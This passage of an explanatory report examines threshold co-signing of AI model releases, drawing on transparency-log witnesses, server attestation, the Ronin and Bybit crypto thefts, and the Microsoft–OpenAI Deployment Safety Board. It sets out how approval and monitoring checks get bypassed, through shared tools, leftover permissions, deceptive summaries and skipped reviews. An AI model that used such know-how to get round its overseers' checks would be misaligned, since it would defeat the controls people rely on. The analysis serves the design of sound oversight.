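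The operator could also hide a log entry added yesterday by continuing to show monitors last month's checkpoint, with its genuine co-signatures. Valsorda's first version of the directory had no defense against this, and the easiest fix was about 15 lines of code to check the times on the co-signatures. The C2SP protocol still lacks a general way for monitors to obtain enough recent signatures, which it lists as unfinished work.

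Co-signatures could attest to more than routine checks of the log. A companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, allows a co-signer to make additional statements about a checkpoint, but these help only clients that know about them. Meunier's *A witness ecosystem* includes auditing and compliance among the guarantees a witness might give. An auditor of AI models could therefore use much of the same software, but would need a separate key or signature type to distinguish its verdicts from routine log checks.

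### Who runs the witnesses

The website witness-network.org matches logs with witnesses. A log's operator proposes adding the log to one of the site's public lists, giving its public key, a contact address and the expected number of requests per day. Participating witnesses download the lists automatically and start accepting checkpoints from new logs. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service that refreshes its lists every 15 minutes. Witness operators do not have to evaluate each log, so they can afford to offer the service free.

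Most of the services are not yet ready for critical use. In April 2026, Google had witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal for full operation) and was still preparing a production witness. In November, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page also listed testing and staging witnesses. The company had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, but its production witness had no launch date. Geomys runs the latest development version of its software, warns that users may encounter bugs, and has not connected its uptime alarms to anyone's phone.

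Sigsum, which also depends on witnesses, records signatures publicly so that the owner of a signing key can notice if a thief has used it. FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025) explains that Sigsum's logs send their current state to witnesses so that users do not have to trust a single party.

Witnesses can be less independent than their number suggests. Transparency.dev describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers that custodians in different places keep running. TrustFabric operates the system, so Transparency.dev treats it as the single "reputational unit" behind all 15. The custodians make it harder to seize or coerce the whole group, but a flaw in the shared design could affect every device, and a 10-of-15 threshold would not protect against that common-cause error.

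Existing witnesses could help keep a record of AI releases consistent, at little extra cost. They have not offered to examine models, and most make no firm promise to be available when a developer wants to release one.

### How an iPhone refuses a server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The server has to read a request to answer it, so encrypting the request in transit does not protect it from the server's own software. Cloud companies usually ask users to trust their promises about that software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which the user's device checks the software before sending a request.

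The check has four parts:

- Measurement: the server's hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and the system computes hashes that identify this code. Nobody can add more code while the server is running.
- Logging: Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in a public transparency log.
- Attestation: the server gives the device cryptographic evidence of its measurements and a public key for encrypting requests. The evidence depends on a secret held in the server's security chip.
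- Refusal: the device looks for a release in the log with the same measurements. It encrypts the request only for servers that match, so other servers cannot read it.

Attestation gives users of a hosted service evidence about files they never receive, because the hardware signs measurements of the software it is running. A similar check could link a hosted AI model to its release manifest, provided the measurements covered the weights, system prompt and safeguards.

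Users then have to trust the hardware. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture and checks them again at the data center, with an outside observer monitoring the process. It then issues the certificate that devices look for. In a report from Apple (2026) covering the year to April 2026, Ernst & Young examined management's claims about the controls over this process. Such a review can expose weak procedures, but the auditor does not approve each new version of the software.

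Researchers might not see a version of the software until after it has begun handling requests. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. The log deters Apple from running malicious software, because the evidence would be permanent and researchers could find it later. In a system for approving AI models, inspection would have to happen before release.

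Apple also makes the chips, signs the code, certifies the servers and writes the software that performs the check on the device. In June 2026, it extended the system to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there for the components that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust (the hardware or keys at the base of the check) from independent vendors. This resembles a 2-of-2 threshold, because a fault in one vendor's product should not be enough to make a compromised server look genuine. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It still controls the software in both its own and Google's data centers, and its devices trust only versions it has approved.

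### How WhatsApp and Google check their servers

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last updated in October 2026, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describe systems with similar aims. They differ in what the user's device checks and what outsiders can inspect:

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device requires | Server measurements that match a release in the public log | Server measurements and log proofs that satisfy rules built into the app | A secret key that Google gives to servers after checking them |
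| Public record | Measurements of all code on the servers | Hashes of code, models and system prompts, in a log run by Cloudflare | Hashes of the servers' application software |
| Outside inspection | Public copies of every production release | Code available to eligible researchers, with models and system prompts kept private | Audits by outside experts, with wider inspection planned as of November 2025 |

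Meta's paper explains how a device can trust a server in a data center. As the server starts, an AMD security processor hashes the first layer of software. That layer contains the expected hash of the next layer and checks the next layer against it before continuing. Later layers check the AI models and other files in a similar way.

When WhatsApp connects, it sends a fresh random number. The AMD processor signs a report that covers the software's measurements, the random number and the server's public key for the session. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, and the public key ties the report to this connection. WhatsApp has AMD's root key built in, so it can check that the report came from a genuine processor.

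The app also requires proof that Cloudflare has logged the software, so Meta cannot quietly switch to an unlogged version. Cloudflare could stop a new version by refusing to sign, but its job is to record the hash, and it does not have to decide whether the software is safe. Its log does not use a Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty than they would with a log that several witnesses co-signed. The security firm Trail of Bits listed this reliance on one central party among its findings. A separate review by NCC Group (2025) did not examine Cloudflare's services, including how it manages its keys.

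Meta's log covers models as well as code. The company's servers load a model only after confirming that its hash is in the log, and Meta logs the system prompt separately. Outsiders can see that Meta has logged a new model, but they cannot inspect the weights to see what changed.

A log alone cannot withdraw a release, because old entries stay in it. Meta also publishes a list of versions that devices should reject. It issues a new list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours, so an attacker cannot keep using an old list for long. Log proofs also expire, after weeks for the basic server software and months for models. Witnesses for AI models could also use short-lived approvals, but then a delay in renewing one could shut down a working model.

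The details of these checks are easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not reproduce the server software from its source code and that verification of private files could fail silently. Publishing a hash is of limited use if nobody can connect it to readable code or if the software keeps running after a check fails.

In Google's system, an internal service checks a server's software and hardware and then issues the secret key. The user's device checks that the server has this key. Google publishes the software's hashes before the server handles requests, but the device relies on Google's decision that the server passed. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the public record and the method of matching software to it. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

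### Where a release can be refused

An enforcement point is the device, machine or legal rule that blocks an action when a required signature is missing. Apple's and Meta's systems show that a user's device can do this for a hosted AI service. Using existing cryptography, the device could refuse to send any data unless the release manifest had a threshold of independent co-signatures as well as a log entry.

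These devices protect users who want the check. Someone who wants to use a model to build a weapon has no reason to want the check, and could reach the model through a website or program that does not check signatures. The company that writes the app can also change the rule. WhatsApp's trusted keys are built into the app, and Meta could replace them in an update, much as developers who hold CHAINIAC's ROOT keys could replace its witnesses.

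For downloadable weights, a user's software could reject files without the required signatures, as Go's download tool does for packages that lack a valid log proof. This would protect people from altered or counterfeit copies, but it would not stop someone from loading the same weights with other software.

Hardware that blocked unapproved weights would be harder to bypass. Apple's servers already reject code that Apple has not signed, and they protect model files from tampering in the same way. A similar lock could require signatures from several organizations. Meta's servers also check the model, but Meta could start the same machine with different software that loads any model. The machine would run, but WhatsApp would refuse to connect to it unless Meta had logged the new software. None of the three companies describes a chip that accepts only weights that outsiders have approved.

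Such a lock could work for hosted models if a developer's data centers used only machines that had it. Someone outside the company would need to confirm this, because an unlocked machine elsewhere could run the model in secret. For published weights, nearly every computer powerful enough to run the model would need the lock, and existing machines would remain unlocked. The hardware would have to recognize weights, which look like any other large array of numbers. It would also have to reject everything not on an approved list, including ordinary research models, because a trivial change to the weights would evade a list of forbidden files. Whoever controlled the approved list would have great power over computing.

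A law can bind people who would otherwise skip a technical check. In many countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug without the regulator's approval, even though the drug would work without it. No law yet makes an AI model's release depend on a threshold of independent co-signatures.

For hosted models, a law could require the developer to obtain the signatures before launch and to shut the service down if the witnesses withdrew them. The service has a known operator, and attestation could help a regulator check which version was running. Nobody can recall downloadable weights, so for those the law would have to be enforced before publication. After that, it could only punish the developer and require download sites and cloud companies to reject unsigned files.

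## Ronin and Bybit: thresholds that were met by thieves

Cryptocurrency companies already hold their money in software that rejects a transfer unless enough keyholders have signed it, and no bank checks the transfer afterwards. In two large thefts, from Ronin in 2022 and Bybit in 2025, the software enforced its signature threshold correctly. The thieves had all the signatures they needed because the signers depended on each other or on the same tool.

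### Ronin: five keys within one company's reach

The company Sky Mavis runs Ronin, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions), for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Nine servers called validators controlled the bridge, and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) and the later *Back to Building* give Sky Mavis's account of what went wrong. The company ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. Axie DAO, an organization linked to the game, ran another. In November 2021, when the network was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

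On March 23, 2022, thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and the leftover permission to obtain five signatures. They took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar). Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. All five signatures were valid, although nobody at Axie DAO had agreed to the withdrawals.

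If each of the nine keys had an independent 5 percent chance of compromise, as in the earlier examples, a thief would get at least five of them about once in 30,000 attempts. Because the old permission was still in place, one break-in at Sky Mavis was enough to get five.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind or got stuck, and a higher threshold would have held up withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. Thieves with the same five signatures would then have needed three more, but any two stuck validators could now halt the bridge, where before it took five.

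The company called the small number of validators the root cause. It soon increased the number to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. This diagnosis seems incomplete. More validators help if other organizations run them, but a single break-in could compromise a hundred validators on one company's machines. Revoking the permission in December would have left the thieves one signature short, even with only nine validators.

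Sky Mavis also replaced its old validators, commissioned audits and offered rewards of up to $1 million for reporting flaws. It had lacked a proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and learned of the theft six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The redesigned bridge would require a person to approve withdrawals as large as the stolen ones. The company promised to repay users from its own funds and a $150 million investment round.

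Witnesses for AI models could drift into a similar arrangement. A short-staffed government institute might let an auditor submit routine approvals in its name, or two auditors might hire the same laboratory for testing. The published signing policy would still list separate organizations. To prevent this, the policy could require witnesses to disclose every such arrangement and could set an automatic expiry on any permission to sign for someone else.

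### Bybit: three signers and one false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, an account whose signing keys stay offline. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer that led to the theft. No single person could move the money, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. The signers all used Safe{Wallet}, a free tool for collecting several people's signatures on a transaction.

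On February 21, 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the transaction gave thieves control of the exchange's cold wallet. In its first notice, Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had "masked the signing interface" and taken more than $1.5 billion. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's CEO, Ben Zhou, as saying that every signer saw the correct address on the screen. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity it calls TraderTraitor.

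Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia to investigate. In an interim report described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), Sygnia said it had found altered code from Safe on every machine used in the signing. It found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The altered code took effect only for Bybit's wallet and one other, which probably belonged to the attackers, so Bybit would have had no warning from Safe's other customers.

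The Safe{Wallet} team confirmed that the attackers had compromised one of its developers' machines and said that outside researchers had found no flaw in the published source code (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025).

Safe had its own form of joint approval. Several people checked changes to the product, and outside experts took part in regular audits, according to heise's *Billion-dollar coup*. Safe has not fully explained how the attackers got around these checks, but Sygnia's findings indicate that they changed the files Safe's servers sent to users. A review of the source code can't catch later changes to those files. The same gap would exist if witnesses approved one set of weights and the developer then served another. Attestation, the hardware check that Apple and Meta use, is meant to close this gap.

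Each of Bybit's signers could also have checked the transaction on the small screen of the hardware device used to approve it. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that the device received different data from what the computer displayed, and that Zhou, who signed last, acknowledged not checking it there. According to Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the industry, Bybit blamed Safe's compromised systems, while Safe accused Bybit of "blind signing", or approving a transaction without verifying its contents.

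Both criticisms seem fair. But CertiK found that the attackers had also made the data resemble an ordinary transfer, so a quick look at the device might not have been enough. A separate view of the item helps signers only if they can understand it.

Thieves had used this kind of deception in October 2024, when they took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another crypto company, after its signers' screens showed them legitimate transactions. By its own account in *The Bybit Incident*, Check Point Research had reported in July 2024 that attackers were manipulating transactions through Safe's system. Zhou later said that Bybit should have moved to a better tool (quoted in heise's *Biggest theft in history*). After the Bybit theft, the exchange commissioned nine security audits and had security experts supervise the whole approval process, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and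 What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025).

The public evidence has gaps. Safe's investigators published only preliminary findings in March 2025, and the attackers had deleted their malicious software from the developer's laptop. Bybit has since finished a full review but will not publish it, for fear of helping other attackers (EconoTimes' *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private* (2026)). Each company also had an interest in blaming the other. But both companies agree that the attackers deceived the signers through a tool that all the signers used, which is the point that matters most for co-signing.

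### Counting what has to fail

How hard a threshold is to defeat depends less on the number of keys than on the smallest number of separate organizations or systems that must fail before a bad item gets enough signatures. For Ronin this number was one, although the rule required five signatures. It was also one for Bybit, because corrupting Safe's interface was enough to mislead all three signers.

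The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a release needs signatures from three of five witnesses. Witnesses A, B and C test models on the same commercial evaluation platform, while D and E have each built their own. If a fault in the platform hides a dangerous capability, A, B and C will all sign in good faith. The release will go ahead even if D and E have found the danger and refused to sign.

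A threshold of four would prevent this, because at least one of D and E would have to agree. In general, the threshold must be larger than the largest group of witnesses that could fail together. Ronin's original rule met this condition by one signature, since Sky Mavis had four keys and withdrawals needed five. Axie DAO's permission brought Sky Mavis's total to five, which was enough to approve a withdrawal alone.

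A higher threshold also makes deadlock more likely. Another option is to count A, B and C as one witness while they share a platform, much as Valsorda's log policy counts several servers with one operator only once. The five witnesses would then have three votes, and with a threshold of two, witnesses on a single platform could not approve a model by themselves. Under either rule, someone has to know what the witnesses share, which could be a cloud provider, a set of test questions or an AI model that grades the answers.

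Sharing some tools could still help. One well-maintained platform may have fewer faults than five that small teams built in a hurry, and common tests make results easier to compare. But many organizations used Safe's tool and outside experts had audited it, and that did not protect Bybit. Witnesses could do most of their work on a shared platform and run some tests of their own on separate systems.

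### Signing without seeing the item

A witness can also keep its key secure, use its own software and still be wrong about what it is approving. This happened in April 2026, when thieves took about $290 million from the crypto project Kelp DAO. Kelp relied on a single verifier, operated by the company LayerZero, to confirm transfers between blockchains. LayerZero described the theft in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026).

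The thieves corrupted two of the data sources the verifier used to check events on the other blockchain, without stealing its key or breaking into the verifier itself. When its remaining sources became unavailable, the verifier relied on the corrupted ones and confirmed transfers that had never taken place. The corrupted sources returned accurate data to everyone else, including LayerZero's own monitoring systems.

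At first LayerZero blamed Kelp for using only one verifier against its advice. Kelp replied that LayerZero's guides had recommended the arrangement, and cited an analysis in which 47 percent of about 2,665 active applications used it. In May, LayerZero admitted that it should not have served as the only verifier for such valuable transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). It began changing its default settings to require five verifiers where possible and never fewer than three, and started writing a second version of its verifier software in another programming language. These changes would give little protection against a similar attack if all the verifiers used the same data sources.

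For an AI release, the corrupted source could be the developer's summary. Suppose a developer sends each of five witnesses a hash, a test report and a ten-page summary, and each signs the hash because the summary is convincing. Those signatures add little, because they show only that outsiders found the developer's account plausible. If the summary leaves out a failed test, all five witnesses will miss it.

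This can go wrong even if the developer is honest. Its staff might test one version of a model in March, release a slightly different one in April and attach the March report without noticing the mismatch. The witness could catch the mistake by comparing the two versions' hashes, but only if it obtained the tested model's hash without relying on the developer. It could then repeat some of the developer's tests and add others the developer had not seen in advance, as far as its access to the model allowed.

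LayerZero's experience also suggests that if that access fails and a witness can't run its own tests before the deadline, it should withhold its signature and say why. Relying on the developer's results instead would keep the release on schedule, but the witness would no longer be checking the model independently.

Thieves also exploited the timing of approvals when they stole about $285 million from the trading platform Drift in April 2026. Drift required two of five council members to approve major changes, and the thieves tricked two members into signing away control in advance. The signatures stayed valid indefinitely, and the platform carried out approved changes at once. In *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution to give people time to notice mistakes. Witnesses for AI models could likewise publish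 their signatures a few days before the release.

### Where the comparison is weak

These cases don't show how often thresholds fail, because prevented thefts usually don't make the news. They also don't show that a single signer would have done better. The break-in at Sky Mavis would also have compromised a bridge that needed only the company's signature, and Safe's false screen would have misled a single executive just as easily as it misled three.

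Bybit's signers also faced an easier question than witnesses to an AI release would. They knew where the money was supposed to go, and a reliable display would have shown them that something was wrong. A witness could have complete access to a model, test it on separate systems and still misjudge the danger. On the other hand, exchanges move money routinely, which encourages people to approve transfers out of habit, while major model releases are rare enough for witnesses to spend days or weeks on each one.

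An AI release also differs from the Bybit case in who might mislead the signers. Bybit wanted its signers to stop a bad transfer, but outside criminals deceived them. An AI developer prepares much of the evidence for its own release and benefits if the witnesses approve. An established company is much less likely than a thief to forge that evidence, but it has more opportunity to choose what the witnesses see.

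The largest difference is what happens after a mistake. Cryptocurrency transfers take effect almost immediately, and the sender can't reverse them. In early March 2025, Zhou said investigators could still trace 77 percent of Bybit's stolen funds, but only 3 percent had been frozen (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). Recovery efforts sometimes freeze more. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that after thieves took a record $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, about 44 percent was frozen within a day or so.

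A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so mistakenly approving one is less serious than mistakenly approving a transfer, provided someone notices before much harm is done. Sky Mavis took six days to notice that more than $600 million was missing, and a dangerous capability could be much harder to spot. Published weights are harder to recover than stolen money, which an exchange can sometimes freeze.

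## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Unlike the cryptocurrency systems, it had no software to block a release that lacked approval. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also allegedly told the company's directors that the joint board had approved GPT-4 features when it had not.

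### What the board reviewed

Microsoft described the board's review process in a policy document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. The document dates the process to 2021, before any law or outside commitment required such a review (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft and OpenAI together defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in another product.

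The review included assessing what the model could do. Drawing on Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard and OpenAI's experience of releasing models, staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how the companies had identified, measured and managed risks. Where appropriate, the documents covered third-party evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. According to Microsoft, the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each finished product, where it could add safeguards such as content filters.

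Microsoft's description leaves out the thresholds themselves, the board's members, its voting rule and what happened if the companies disagreed. If both had to consent, the board was a 2-of-2 system with a blocking minority of 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so either company could stop a release.

### The India test

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing on people in India who did not know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

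Microsoft first denied that its test in India had used GPT-4 and then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said that "Sydney", the name the chatbot used, was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models" that the company began testing in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). That statement could still be accurate, because Microsoft might have put a newer model into an existing feature.

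On November 23, 2022, while the feature was still obscure, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum about disturbing replies from Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and they may have come from an older model.

OpenAI director Natasha McCauley learned of the test from an employee, who asked her as she left a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker account quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

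It's less clear how much responsibility OpenAI bears for the test. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi summarizes a Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. This seems to conflict with the report that OpenAI advised against the test, unless the company objected and then let the matter drop.

In either case, the joint board's approval was only a promise between two companies. Microsoft had the model, the servers and the search engine, so it could start the test without anyone's signature. A public log of approvals would not have stopped the test, and might not have exposed it, because a deployment that nobody submits for approval leaves no entry. Only someone who already knew that a new model was running in India could have recognized that an approval was missing. If Bing had given users proof of which model was answering, Gupta or a journalist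 could have searched the log for that model's hash and found no approval.

An enforcement point could have blocked the test if Microsoft did not control it alone. For example, OpenAI could have encrypted the weights and given the key only to servers whose hardware proved they were running agreed software. That software would have accepted requests from Microsoft's engineers, who needed the model to develop Bing, but rejected requests from the public until both companies had signed a release. This would have been difficult to arrange, since OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers.

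The signing policy would also have needed to define a release clearly. Search companies often try out changes on small groups of users, and the team running a trial may not consider it a release. The definition should cover any version of the model, finished or not, that people outside the two companies can use.

Microsoft could switch off the hosted test, but Mowshowitz argues that it may have had permanent effects because its results entered the data used to train later models. This is speculative, and Bing's public launch in February 2023 attracted far more attention than the test and probably produced much more text about Sydney.

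### The disputed GPT-4 approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and learned that the joint board had approved only one. The numbers come from Hagey's reporting, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and Mowshowitz both summarize. The two summaries therefore do not corroborate each other, and neither includes a reply from Altman on this point. Altman may have been mistaken about the approvals rather than dishonest.

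Toner and McCauley later described a wider problem in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Both had reason to defend their decision to remove Altman in November 2023, which OpenAI reversed within days. But even directors who trusted Altman completely would have had to rely on his word about the three approvals until they saw the documents.

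A signed record would have worked well here. If each enhancement had its own written description, members of the joint board could have signed the hash of every description they approved. A director who heard that all three had passed could then have asked for three sets of signatures and checked them against the members' public keys. Altman could have produced only one valid set. The director would not have needed to search the whole log or understand the technology, because anyone who claims an approval can reasonably be asked to produce it.

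The descriptions would have to be precise. If the only signed entry read "GPT-4 enhancements", an executive could honestly believe it covered all three. To keep unreleased features secret, companies could add a long random number to each description before hashing it, publish only the hash, and give the directors the description and the number. Without the random number, a competitor could guess likely descriptions, hash them and look for a match.

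### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

Another dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying this.

Murati gave a similar account under oath, in a video deposition shown at the trial in May 2026. Murati said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

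Accounts differ on what happened next. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contends that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. AI Directory reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, got a different answer and sent the model through the board anyway. If that is right, the review took place because one executive checked what another had told her.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that directors could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and his opinion assumed that Molo would prove the facts. Mowshowitz, a strong critic of Altman, thought that skipping the review was "not crazy" but that lying about the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable.

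Several of the people involved have competing interests. Musk runs xAI, a rival AI company, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI has argued the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Murati now leads another AI company. The sworn testimony is still stronger evidence than an anonymous account, but it may not be independent of Hagey's reporting, since Mowshowitz suspects Murati was one of Hagey's sources.

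Altman and the lawyers disagreed about whether the model needed approval at all, so a log that recorded only approvals would not have resolved the argument. The signing policy would have to require a signature for exemptions too, or a developer could avoid its witnesses by calling a new model a minor update. A lawyer could sign a statement giving the model's hash, the rule that exempted it and the reason. Murati could then have checked the claimed exemption without asking anyone, and dated entries would now show whether a review took place before release.

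### Why a business partner is a weak witness

Microsoft stood to profit directly from the OpenAI releases it was approving. It invested about $13 billion in OpenAI through early 2023, and planning documents from that period set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft also wanted to use the models in its own products.

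There were still good reasons to involve Microsoft. It had skilled testers and close access to the models, which many outside bodies lack, and a dangerous or embarrassing product would hurt its reputation. But approval from a company that wants the launch provides little evidence of safety.

A hypothetical example shows how little approval from a partner eager to launch can reveal about a model's safety. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and the partner approves 88 of the 90 safe models and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. About 8 percent of the models it approves are dangerous, barely below the original 10 percent. An independent witness with stricter standards approves 81 of the safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones, so about 2 percent of the models it approves are dangerous. But the witness also blocks nine safe models, compared with the partner's two.

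The partner's refusals are much more informative than its approvals. In this example it refuses four models, two of which are dangerous. Refusing goes against the partner's financial interest, so others should take the warning seriously.

In India, though, Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's reluctance. Microsoft also went ahead with Bing's chatbot in February 2023 after OpenAI warned that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That month, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended testing with the public by saying that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

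Mehdi had a point, since public use does reveal problems that testers miss. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it was poorly placed to insist on any objections it had. A witness needs both the right to refuse and enough independence to survive the consequences of refusing.

The two companies also prepared the board's evidence, so a flaw in their tests could have misled every reviewer. In the same 2023 document, Microsoft supported a role for outsiders by backing a globally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models.

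### Whether the board still exists

The joint board's current status is unclear. In December 2023, two months after Microsoft described the joint board, OpenAI published its own safety plan, under which executives make release decisions and directors can reverse them (Tong, in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). Neither that plan nor OpenAI's current framework requires outside consent.

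OpenAI restructured in 2025 and reached an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's own safety committee, said the agreements largely confirmed that the committee would keep its existing powers. The committee's other three members also sit on OpenAI's board of directors. The committee therefore cannot substitute for a second organization's approval, and its continued existence does not show whether the joint board is still active.

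The companies could have let the joint board lapse without the public noticing. Under a published signing policy, OpenAI would have had to issue a new version to drop the requirement for Microsoft's signature. If that policy were in a public log, anyone could see when it changed and who approved the change.

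## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: release, shutdown and return

Microsoft could test GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval because the board had no way to enforce its decisions. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to shut the model down worldwide. Unlike the board, the government could enforce its decision, but it had no published standard for when to issue such an order.

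### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new AI models voluntary. He had dropped an earlier draft in May because he was concerned that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". That draft would have required a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

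The Federal Register published the final text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and similar tasks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials.

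The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public launch.

The threshold determines which models the government wants to examine. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer could submit a model, wait 30 days and release it whatever the testers found.

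Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck argued that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

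However, the clause limits only how officials can interpret section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold by law, including export control, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order created no new veto over AI releases, but the government could still use export control as one.

### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and chose not to publish it. Axios reported in September that companies at a meeting in early August could read the document but not scan or photograph it, so they have largely had to rely on memory.

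Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government keeps a model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes it less likely that the tested model will differ from the one users receive.

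The framework excludes open models, which have downloadable weights. Advance review matters most for these releases because a developer cannot take them back.

Outsiders know little about how companies have used the framework since. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in September, after slowing the release to add safety tests (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Because the rules are secret, it is hard to tell whether a government review also affected the timing. A few days after Astra's debut, Axios' sources said companies still lacked clear answers on how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models the framework covered. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

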